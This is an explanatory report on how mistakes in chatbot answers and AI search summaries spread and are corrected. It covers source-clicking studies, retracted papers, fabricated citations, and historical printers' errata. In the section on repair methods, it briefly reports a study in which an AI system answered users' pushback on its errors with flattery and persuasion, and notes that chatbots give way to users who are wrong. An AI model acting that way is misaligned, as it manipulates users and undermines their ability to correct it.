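When 500 people ask a chatbot, how well one person's checking protects the others depends on how many of them get the same mistake. If all 500 do, one checker can still warn the rest. If each person has a 1% chance of checking and only 50 get the mistake, the chance that at least one of them checks is about 39%. If only one person gets it, the chance is 1%. The checker may also have trouble convincing others, because someone who hears the warning may repeat the question, get the right answer and decide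 that the warning was mistaken. With AI Overviews, a repeated search may not show an overview. Sielinski cites a study in which repeated searches differed 33% of the time in whether one appeared.

Some of the protection remains. AI answers usually reach the same verdict when someone repeats a question, so a mistake in one person's answer will often be in other people's too. Audits also help by measuring how often answers are wrong, but readers can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

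### How often people open the sources

People rarely open the pages that an AI Overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

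The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. They also reconstructed the results pages by rerunning the searches in April, when some pages probably had a different overview or none. People who see overviews also tend to ask different kinds of questions, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

A randomized experiment avoids that last problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who mainly searched with Google and used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change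 or weren't sure whether there had been one.

About 42% of searches triggered an overview, and for those searches the two groups behaved very differently:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimated these figures at 39.8% and 34.5%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page.

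People who lost the overviews rated their search experience as highly as people who kept them, including how easy it was to find information. Users don't seem to miss whatever effort the overviews save, although a general rating after two weeks might not reflect small time savings. The experiment also didn't cover phones or people who rarely browse the web.

The researchers sent the remaining 295 participants to Google's AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed clicked on outside websites even less, but many left the study or found ways around the extension, so this result is only suggestive.

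Without an overview, many people open a page to find an answer rather than to check one, so the experiment mainly shows that fewer people read the sources when an overview appears. Clicks on links inside an overview are closer to checking, and Agarwal and Sen found that these made up about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, there were about three such clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Chapekis and colleagues found but still very few.

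A missing click is also hard to interpret. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who leaves without clicking may have found what they needed, an outcome search engineers call "good abandonment". But a person who believes a wrong answer also leaves without clicking.

Checking a whole overview takes far more effort than reading it. On the health questions Agnoli and colleagues studied, overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average, and the typical overview was only 283 words long. On a phone, a reader may have to tap "Show more" before any sources appear. Few users check an answer for themselves, although the legal argument that they can is correct.

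### Visits to Wikipedia and news sites

Fewer clicks also mean fewer readers for the shared pages where someone might notice a mistake. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the effect on Wikipedia. Google introduced overviews to all US users in May 2024 and began introducing them in the European Union only in 2025, so the study compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

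After May, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month. Xu and colleagues quote a fall of about 15% from this study, but its October 2026 version supports only about 5%.

The fall is much smaller than in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and most searches there showed no overview. The evidence is also weaker, because something else could have drawn readers away from English Wikipedia at the same time. The margin for such unrelated changes is fairly thin. The German comparison still shows a fall if unrelated changes after May were up to 40% as large as the biggest change before May, and the French comparison does if they were up to 35% as large.

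Chatbots seem to have a similar effect. Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) found in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* that people engaged less with Wikipedia where ChatGPT provided comparable content.

For news, the best evidence is self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who don't use the service for news, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. This suggests that roughly four in ten chatbot news users (4 out of 9) always or often click through. Most of the gap between chatbots and search therefore reflects how few people get news from chatbots.

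The four-in-ten figure is probably too high, since people may overestimate how careful they are. Encouragingly, people who click through from a chatbot are more likely than those who click through from search to say they want to verify the news or find out more about the source, so a larger share of their clicks may be genuine checks. They are less likely to say they want more detail (51%, compared with 59%).

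### Whether links make people believe an answer

Links can make an answer more believable even to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

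Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links raised it less than relevant ones. Participants checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, even though the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. But some of these people may already have been doubtful, so the links may not be the only reason for their lower ratings.

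Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults and found that invented or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. People were also as willing to share an answer with a friend when its references were invented or broken as when they were valid. These results may differ from the smaller experiment's because invented references usually look relevant to the subject, whereas random ones often don't. The effect was an average, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including inflation but not vaccines or climate change.

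In one experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), every statement was correct, and people tended to rate the statements as more accurate when they came with citations. Higher trust is good when the answer is correct, but a reader who doesn't open the links responds in much the same way to a good reference and a plausible bad one.

### Whether people notice mistakes

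People are poor at spotting a wrong answer by reading it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer and asked how accurate it was. Participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

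Some versions of the screenshot showed source icons or a label with the chatbot's confidence, but these made little difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. That counts somewhat against the two experiments in which citations raised trust, although a test with icons in a screenshot is weaker evidence than one with links people can open. Because people couldn't open the sources, the experiment also can't show how well they would have done if they had checked. Warren and colleagues cite other research in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI answer, but still relied on some wrong ones.

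In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify answers some of the time, most often by looking online or reviewing the AI's sources. Only 14 people said they always do. These answers are compatible with the low rates in experiments, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say they check sometimes. About 39% said they double-check when the stakes are high, so an average rate may understate how often people check the answers that matter most to them.

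Not everyone opens the links, even when asked to assess an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but the click rate was only about 12%, and they rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

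People make much better use of evidence when they don't have to find it themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes an experiment by Warren, Sun, Shklovski and Augenstein in which participants judged claims with the evidence displayed beside the AI's verdict. They consistently relied on that evidence, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. They also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had withheld the sources' names.

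A chatbot could do the same by showing the relevant sentence from each source next to the claim it supports. Several people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for something like this. Readers would not have to search through a long page, but they would still depend on the software to copy the sentence accurately and include any qualification in the next one.

### When a follow-up question is a check

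Click rates may miss another kind of checking. Unlike readers of a printed book, chatbot users can ask where a claim came from or whether the answer is right. Many people who use chatbots for news already ask follow-up questions.

A follow-up question is a useful check if the reply draws on evidence that the first answer didn't use. Suppose a chatbot gets one date in ten wrong. If its second answer were independent of its first, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a chatbot that answers from its training is likely to repeat what it learned, and its first answer is now part of its input. If it always repeats its mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%, but the reader is more confident. Asking the chatbot how sure it is has the same weakness.

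Asking for a new web search can bring independent evidence if it finds a page that the first answer didn't use and whose author didn't copy the claim from the same place. Asking for the exact passage behind a claim also helps, if the reader then opens the page to confirm that the passage is there. A second chatbot is only partly independent of the first, because companies train their models on many of the same texts. If the two disagree, the reader has good reason to look further, but agreement is less reassuring. Few people consult a second chatbot, which was among the least common ways of checking in Warren and colleagues' survey.

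Follow-up checks can work well when the model has the source in its input. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems a set of papers and asked how far earlier work had already answered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This raised the share of correct claims from 32% (12 of 38) to 64% (9 of 14), though the sample is small and more than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong.

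When a reader's follow-up question gets a chatbot to correct a mistake, the correction appears only in that private conversation. Other people who received the same mistake will not see it unless the reader tells them.

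## Retracted studies and invented references

When a journal concludes that a paper it published is seriously flawed, it can issue a retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Anyone who looks up the paper can see the notice, unlike a correction made in a private chat.

AI systems can weaken the safeguard of retraction by repeating a retracted finding without mentioning the notice. They also invent studies, and invented references now appear in published papers, where they look like real ones.

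### How journals record a retraction, and how it gets lost

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally keeps the text online unchanged, adds the word "RETRACTED" to the title, and publishes a notice that gives the reasons. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for scholarly papers, records the retraction so that other software can look it up. It also now distributes a database of notices from many publishers, built by the news site Retraction Watch. The database lists more than 55,000 retractions, over 10,000 of them from 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Retractions are still rare, at about 11 for every 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024.

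A retracted finding may still be true. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) counted the reasons listed in the database for about 12,600 retractions. Of these, 27% involved errors or unreliable results, and 22% involved manipulated peer review or a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. Another 10% involved duplicate publication, where the results may be sound.

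AI systems often have only the text of a paper and can't tell from it that the journal has retracted the paper. A model may have learned the paper before the retraction notice came out, or from a copy without the notice. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, nearly a third. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. These figures are approximate, because Gracia matched papers by title and year and used an AI model to check the matches. They also don't cover the private training data of ChatGPT or Gemini.

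A system that searches may retrieve a copy of a retracted paper that lacks the retraction notice. Thelwall (2026) points out in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* that the journal can mark its own page, but a reader may still find an archived copy from before the retraction or a Wikipedia article that relies on the paper.

The system may also never look up the paper's status. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of the runs that Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann recorded. Their questions were about consumer subjects, so the rate for questions about research may differ. Even if the system searches, it may find the paper's abstract and miss the retraction notice unless it also checks the journal's page or Crossref.

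### Whether chatbots notice retractions

In August 2025, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted 173 of them. The rest had a formal expression of concern or had drawn criticism on sites such as PubPeer, where researchers discuss published work. The team asked ChatGPT to evaluate each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality.

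Retraction Watch's article does not name the version of ChatGPT, but Thelwall's later paper describes the test as one without online checks. It also left open whether ChatGPT had learned of the retractions and failed to mention them, or had never learned of them.

Thelwall's study of April 2026 therefore asked models directly whether a paper had been retracted. It used three open-weight models that ran offline and could not search: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each received the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers from the earlier set. Journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models may well have learned about the retractions. Even so, they wrongly classified 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers as not retracted.

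The models had learned about a few retractions. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average. But their explanations for the retractions were usually wrong. Gemma correctly identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted, but gave data fabrication as a reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper had instead misdescribed where the materials came from, how the team measured them and how it processed the data.

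Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. When the models had the full text, they made 55 false accusations in about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). Nearly half of the runs gave no usable answer. For one sound mathematics paper, a model invented a detailed retraction notice that named the wrong journal and accused the paper's authors of plagiarism.

Retractions are so rare that even this low error rate makes the models a poor way to screen papers. Suppose someone submits the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers, 11 of them retracted. The three models identified about 15% of retracted papers on average, so a typical model would find about two of the 11. They wrongly flagged about 0.06% of sound papers when given only the title and abstract, or about six here. Most flagged papers would therefore be sound, and the model would miss nine retracted ones. The real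 result would probably be worse, because most retracted papers are much less famous than those in the test.

In a test described by Retraction Watch, Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with one of the highest numbers of retractions in the world. Another 50 were Boldt's sound papers, and the other 32 were by different people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers.

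This gap suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation instead of the status of each paper. When the team tested seven of the chatbots again three months later, some gave vaguer answers, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". In its article, Retraction Watch doesn't say whether the chatbots could search, but if they could, they evidently didn't look up every paper.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. For each tool, the table gives the number of papers, out of 15, on which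 it answered all five questions correctly, and the number it included in an overview or list without a warning.

| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

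The three lowest-scoring tools are all products for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which the companies don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical research. They say ChatGPT 5 and Claude search more widely, but the results don't separate answers that used a search from those that didn't. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The test used only 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little.

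AI companies have since replaced most of these chatbots with stronger ones, so the rates may be out of date. The rates also measure performance on papers that researchers chose because they had been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers, but most ordinary questions would not involve a retracted paper.

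*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research systems as 1 minus the share of their supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. A system that cites broadly would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. A high average could therefore hide serious failures in fields where retractions are common.

### Researchers cite retracted papers too

Human authors often miss retractions too. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly works. Of these, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, though one had 637. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so authors who cited them could usually have found out.

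Some of these authors may have cited a paper to discuss its retraction. Gracia could confirm the details of only 24 citations, too few to estimate a rate. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results.

Fake papers also keep attracting citations after they are retracted. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* followed 12 such papers, which averaged 4.3 citations before retraction and 4.1 afterwards. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found similar problems in reviews that combine evidence from many studies, one of which cited 13 retracted paper-mill articles. A US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attack, cited another review that used at least five paper-mill articles. The citation alone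 doesn't show that the rule depended on the fake evidence.

These figures can't be compared directly with the chatbot tests, because they measure how many retracted papers were cited, whereas the tests measure how often a system failed to recognise one. But they show that a public notice protects only readers who see it. A chatbot or word processor could show the notice to many more readers by automatically looking up each reference in Crossref, which is tedious for a person with a hundred references.

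Models seem able to use information about a text's status when they have it. Three of the papers in Thelwall's sound set turned out to have been retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models recognised this in eight of nine answers. Gracia found something similar with errors in European Union laws. In October 2026, five models were given the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side and chose the correct one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When labels gave each version's date and identified it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the experiment suggests that the main problem was missing information about each text's status.

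### Invented references in published papers

A retracted paper at least exists, so a reader can find it and see the retraction notice. AI systems also name papers that nobody wrote, and they sometimes link to pages that never existed. If an author copies an invented reference without checking it, the reference becomes part of the published literature.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026) measured how often biomedical papers cite invented references. They examined nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, with 125.6 million references. Of these, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to the record of a real paper. A program compared the title in each of these references with the title in the record. Further checks excluded mismatches caused by formatting errors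 or abbreviated titles. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them listed it.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a "12-fold" increase, which appears to refer to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose slightly faster because some papers had several. Even in early 2026, the audit detected no fabricated references in more than 99% of papers.

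Three reviewers checked 500 of the results and judged that the program was right 91% of the time when it flagged a reference as fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, and the program never checked those that had no PubMed identifier. The true number of fabricated references could therefore be considerably higher.

The audit also can't show that AI invented the references. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of the first popular chatbots would have reached print. But paper mills may be responsible for some of it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and had 15 fabricated references in total. Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which could also happen if careless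 authors copied a few from a chatbot.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues found stronger signs that AI is a major cause. They checked 111 million references in papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and from three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Even before chatbots became popular, every collection had some references that no database could match, because of misspelled titles and obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Invented references were more common in fields and individual papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

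The two audits give very different estimates of how common invented references are. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025 were invented. For the last quarter of that year, Topaz and colleagues found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references they checked, about a twentieth of the other estimate. Much of the gap probably comes from their methods. Topaz and colleagues required an identifier and filtered out doubtful cases, while Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole increase in unmatched titles to invention. The evidence that invented references are increasing is therefore much better than the evidence on how many there are.

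A smaller study shows how easily such counts can go wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be matched to any identifiable work. Most of the 17% came from errors in the study's own checking. After rechecking the references in the surveys' original files instead of text extracted from PDFs, the study found only 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real paper with invented authors and a changed title or place of publication.

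Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented ones remained. Programs can help, but they also flag real references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the program that caught the most problems found 32 of 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of 71 good ones. An editor who used it would still have to check about half of the good references by hand.

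### AI-written pages as sources

AI search systems cite ordinary web pages, some of them written by AI, so an invented claim can become a source without appearing in a journal. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whose answers cited 26,266 different pages. The study could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 3,056 pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

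Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited and never flagged a human-written page, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. The human texts all dated from before 2022, so the test didn't measure how Pangram classifies pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI. The researchers also looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they could not confirm the labels that way.

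The audit's 16% figure does not show whether chatbots favour or avoid AI-written pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, but their estimate covers a later date and a broader category than the audit's. They also found such text on 11.6% of pages on well-connected websites, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones. This difference matters because nearly all the flagged pages in the audit came from outside the 25 most cited websites.

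An AI-written page can be accurate, and the flagged pages included some from government websites. AI-written text is more worrying when nobody has checked it. One of the sites with the most flagged pages was Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it makes mistakes. Chatbots cited 28 of its flagged pages, so someone who followed one of those links to check a chatbot's answer would have found another AI system's answer.

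### How an invented claim returns as a source

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a travel blogger that workers painted the Eiffel Tower green in 1920. The blogger publishes the claim, and another site uses AI to rewrite the post. When someone later asks a chatbot about the tower's colours, it finds both pages and cites them. The citations exist, are relevant and support the claim, so a careful reader who opened both might take them for independent confirmation, although both come from the same mistake.

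Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' citations. When several papers cite the same invented study, it can get its own entry, and an author who searches for the title may take that entry as evidence that the study exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024. In their own audit, they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so an invented reference becomes harder to detect the more often people copy it.

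They also warn that future models will learn invented references from published papers, though they did not measure this. It is plausible, because companies train models on many of the same open-access papers. A model that had seen an invented title in a dozen reference lists would be more likely to predict it than one that had never seen it. Users might then mistake the model's answer for confirmation from another source.

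False sources also spread in print. But the story that Laurens Coster invented printing rested on a manuscript that survived, so a scholar could eventually use the manuscript to discredit it. The green Eiffel Tower claim began in a private chat that the blogger may have deleted, so a reader who suspects that the two web pages share an origin may find nothing earlier than the blog post.

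## How errors in AI answers are corrected

If a travel blogger repeats a chatbot's made-up claim that the Eiffel Tower was painted green in 1920, and a historian shows that it wasn't, the blogger can correct the post. But the chatbot may keep repeating the claim, and people who already believe it may never hear that it was wrong. Printers had a similar problem when they found a mistake in a book they had already sold.

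### How printers corrected a book

The easiest time to correct a book was while it was on the press. The printer could stop and change the type, but usually kept the faulty sheets, so copies of one edition could differ. According to *correcting mistakes*, a post on The Collation, the Folger Shakespeare Library's blog, the title page of one petition to Parliament survives with both "Ciizens" and "Citizens". Geoffrey Whitney's *Choice of Emblemes* (1586) includes a warning that many leaves still had mistakes the printer had corrected during the run, according to Early Printed Books' *errata list*.

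If the printed sheets were still in the shop, a worker could paste a slip of paper over the mistake. In a 1613 edition of the King James Bible, a slip with the name "Jesus" covers "Judas". For a longer passage, the printer could cut out the leaf and put in a new one. Neither method helped once customers had taken their copies home. Gonville & Caius College's *Errata* explains that printers distributed books so quickly that they often couldn't correct them all.

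The more common remedy was an errata list, which printers usually added at the back of the book after finishing the main text. Each entry gave the page and line, then the mistake and its correction in the form "for X read Y", according to The New York Review of Books' *Whoopsy Daisy*. Mistakes found later went uncorrected until a new edition, if there was one.

The historian Ann Blair studied errata lists in *Errata Lists and the Reader as Corrector* (2007), and Repo's *Errors and Corrections* (2018) summarises her distinction between two kinds. Some lists were meant to be complete, such as the one in the 1523 edition of Erasmus's *Adages*, which lists between 350 and 400 mistakes in 800 pages. Others began with a general apology, gave only the serious mistakes and left the rest to the reader.

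In early printed books, readers did most of the work of correcting errors. In 1576 the printer of William Lambarde's *A Perambulation of Kent* listed more than 100 mistakes and asked buyers to correct them in ink before they started reading. Smyth, in *Queer Failure and Early Modern Books*, quotes the printer as reasoning that each reader had one copy to correct, while the printer would have had 600.

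Some readers corrected their books as instructed, at least in part. One owner of Richard Flecknoe's epigrams changed "company" to "presence", as the errata list instructed, but didn't write in two missing lines from the same list. A reader of the Italian grammarian Antonio Mancinelli went further and copied out two missing sections from another edition. In a note to later owners, quoted in the Newberry Library's *Printer's Errors*, this reader blamed the printer and not the author.

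### The two jobs of an erratum

An erratum gave readers the right words and told them publicly that the earlier ones were wrong. That notice matters most to people who have already used the mistake. A scholar who had quoted Flecknoe's "company" could learn from the list that the quotation needed changing. If a new edition had printed "presence" without comment, the text would have been right, but the scholar would have had two conflicting editions and no explanation.

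Printers didn't always want to do the second job. In Mancinelli's book, the printer repeated one page and left out another. In some copies, the printer changed the mark that showed the order of the pages, which hid the mistake but left the wrong text in place.

Printers who admitted their mistakes often had selfish reasons. Da Costa (2018), in *Negligence and Virtue*, finds that errata notices became more common in English books because writers and printers saw their value for marketing and persuasion, not because printers had become more vigilant. A London Review of Books review of Anthony Grafton's *The Culture of Correction in Renaissance Europe* points out that books seemed more accurate when they displayed their mistakes. Authors also used the notices to blame their printers. These motives don't make an errata list less useful to readers, as long as its corrections are right.

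Errata lists had more serious weaknesses than vanity. Blair found that only a small percentage of early books had one, and the lists often contained new mistakes. Even a good list could be forgotten when a book was reprinted. Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* came out in 1590 with a list of faults, but many of them remained in the 1596 reprint.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall, and the person sees the current figure of 330 on the tower's website. The person has found the mistake, but the chatbot's maker still has to find its cause. The model may have learned the old height in training, or the system may have retrieved an old guidebook, or it may have retrieved the right page and still written the wrong number. The user can't tell from the answer which of these happened, and a repair that works for one cause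 may do nothing for the others.

To investigate a reported error, the company can check which pages the system retrieved, if it kept a record, and ask the question again. But answers vary from run to run, so the error is harder to confirm than a printed one, which a printer could see on the page. If the system answers the question wrongly 10% of the time, an engineer who asks five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the mistake, and may conclude that the user was confused. After a repair, the engineer would need 29 correct answers in a row before the chance of getting such a run with the fault still there fell below 5%.

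### Five ways to repair it

The simplest way to correct an error is to tell the chatbot it is wrong. The next reply will probably give the correct figure, 330 metres, but the correction applies only to that conversation.

A chatbot may also resist correction. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in an AI system's output. The more they pushed back, the more the system used flattery and other methods of persuasion. Axios adds that the more familiar response, an immediate apology, is often followed by another mistake. An apology is weak evidence that an error has been corrected, because a chatbot may also give way to a user who is wrong.

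If the mistake came from a web page, the page's owner can correct it. This is often the best repair, since it helps people who read the page and users of any AI system that retrieves the new version. It fails if other sites have copied the mistake, or if the system's answer doesn't match what it retrieves, as when ChatGPT named Francis as Pope after his death although the source it cited already had the right name.

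An AI answer can be wrong even when its source is accurate, which leaves the publisher with nothing to correct. Perplexity told a user that Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia for 25 years, although he spent four of those years as prime minister. The journalist who evaluated the answer for the EBU suspected that the error came from a source that correctly said Putin had ruled the country for 25 years.

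A company can also block an answer by stopping its system from replying to a certain question or using a certain website. After AI Overviews produced a series of embarrassing mistakes in 2024, Google changed the rules for when overviews appear on health searches, as Search Engine Land reported. Blocking is quick, and the company doesn't need to know why the answer was wrong. But a block on "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" may not catch "Is the Eiffel Tower more than 325 metres tall?", and a broader one would also remove good answers about the tower. Similarly, blocking a website because of one bad page may exclude thousands of good ones.

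Editing the model is more precise, at least in principle. Researchers have developed methods that find the stored numbers that most influence a model's answer about a particular fact and change them without retraining the whole model. An engineer could use one of these methods to make a model answer 330 metres when someone asks for the tower's height.

Editing the height may not correct other answers that depend on it, because a model doesn't work them all out from a single stored figure. Guidebooks that gave the old height often gave it in feet as well, so the model may have learned "1,063 feet" as a separate phrase. After the edit, it could answer 330 metres to one question and 1,063 feet to the next, although 330 metres is 1,083 feet. It might also still rank the tower below a 327-metre building. The engineer can make further edits for these questions, but has to think of the questions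 first, and each edit may change answers that were right. For these reasons, editing is still mainly a research method.

The last option is to train the model further, or train a new one, on texts that give the right height. This can change many related answers together, because the new figure appears in many different sentences. But training is slow and expensive, so no company would do it for one fact, and a reported mistake has to wait for the next model. Even then, the mistake may survive, because decades of guidebooks still give 324 metres and the new model will learn from them too unless someone removes or labels them. The new model may also make mistakes that the old one didn't.

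For a fact like the tower's height, retrieving the official page is probably better than either kind of change to the model, because the owners will update their page when the height changes again.

### What happens when a user reports a mistake

The large AI companies all ask users to report mistakes, but they promise little in return. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* asks people to flag incorrect replies with the thumbs-down button or a report form. Elsewhere in its help pages, OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review the websites and other content that users report, and may then apply filters or take other steps to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources.

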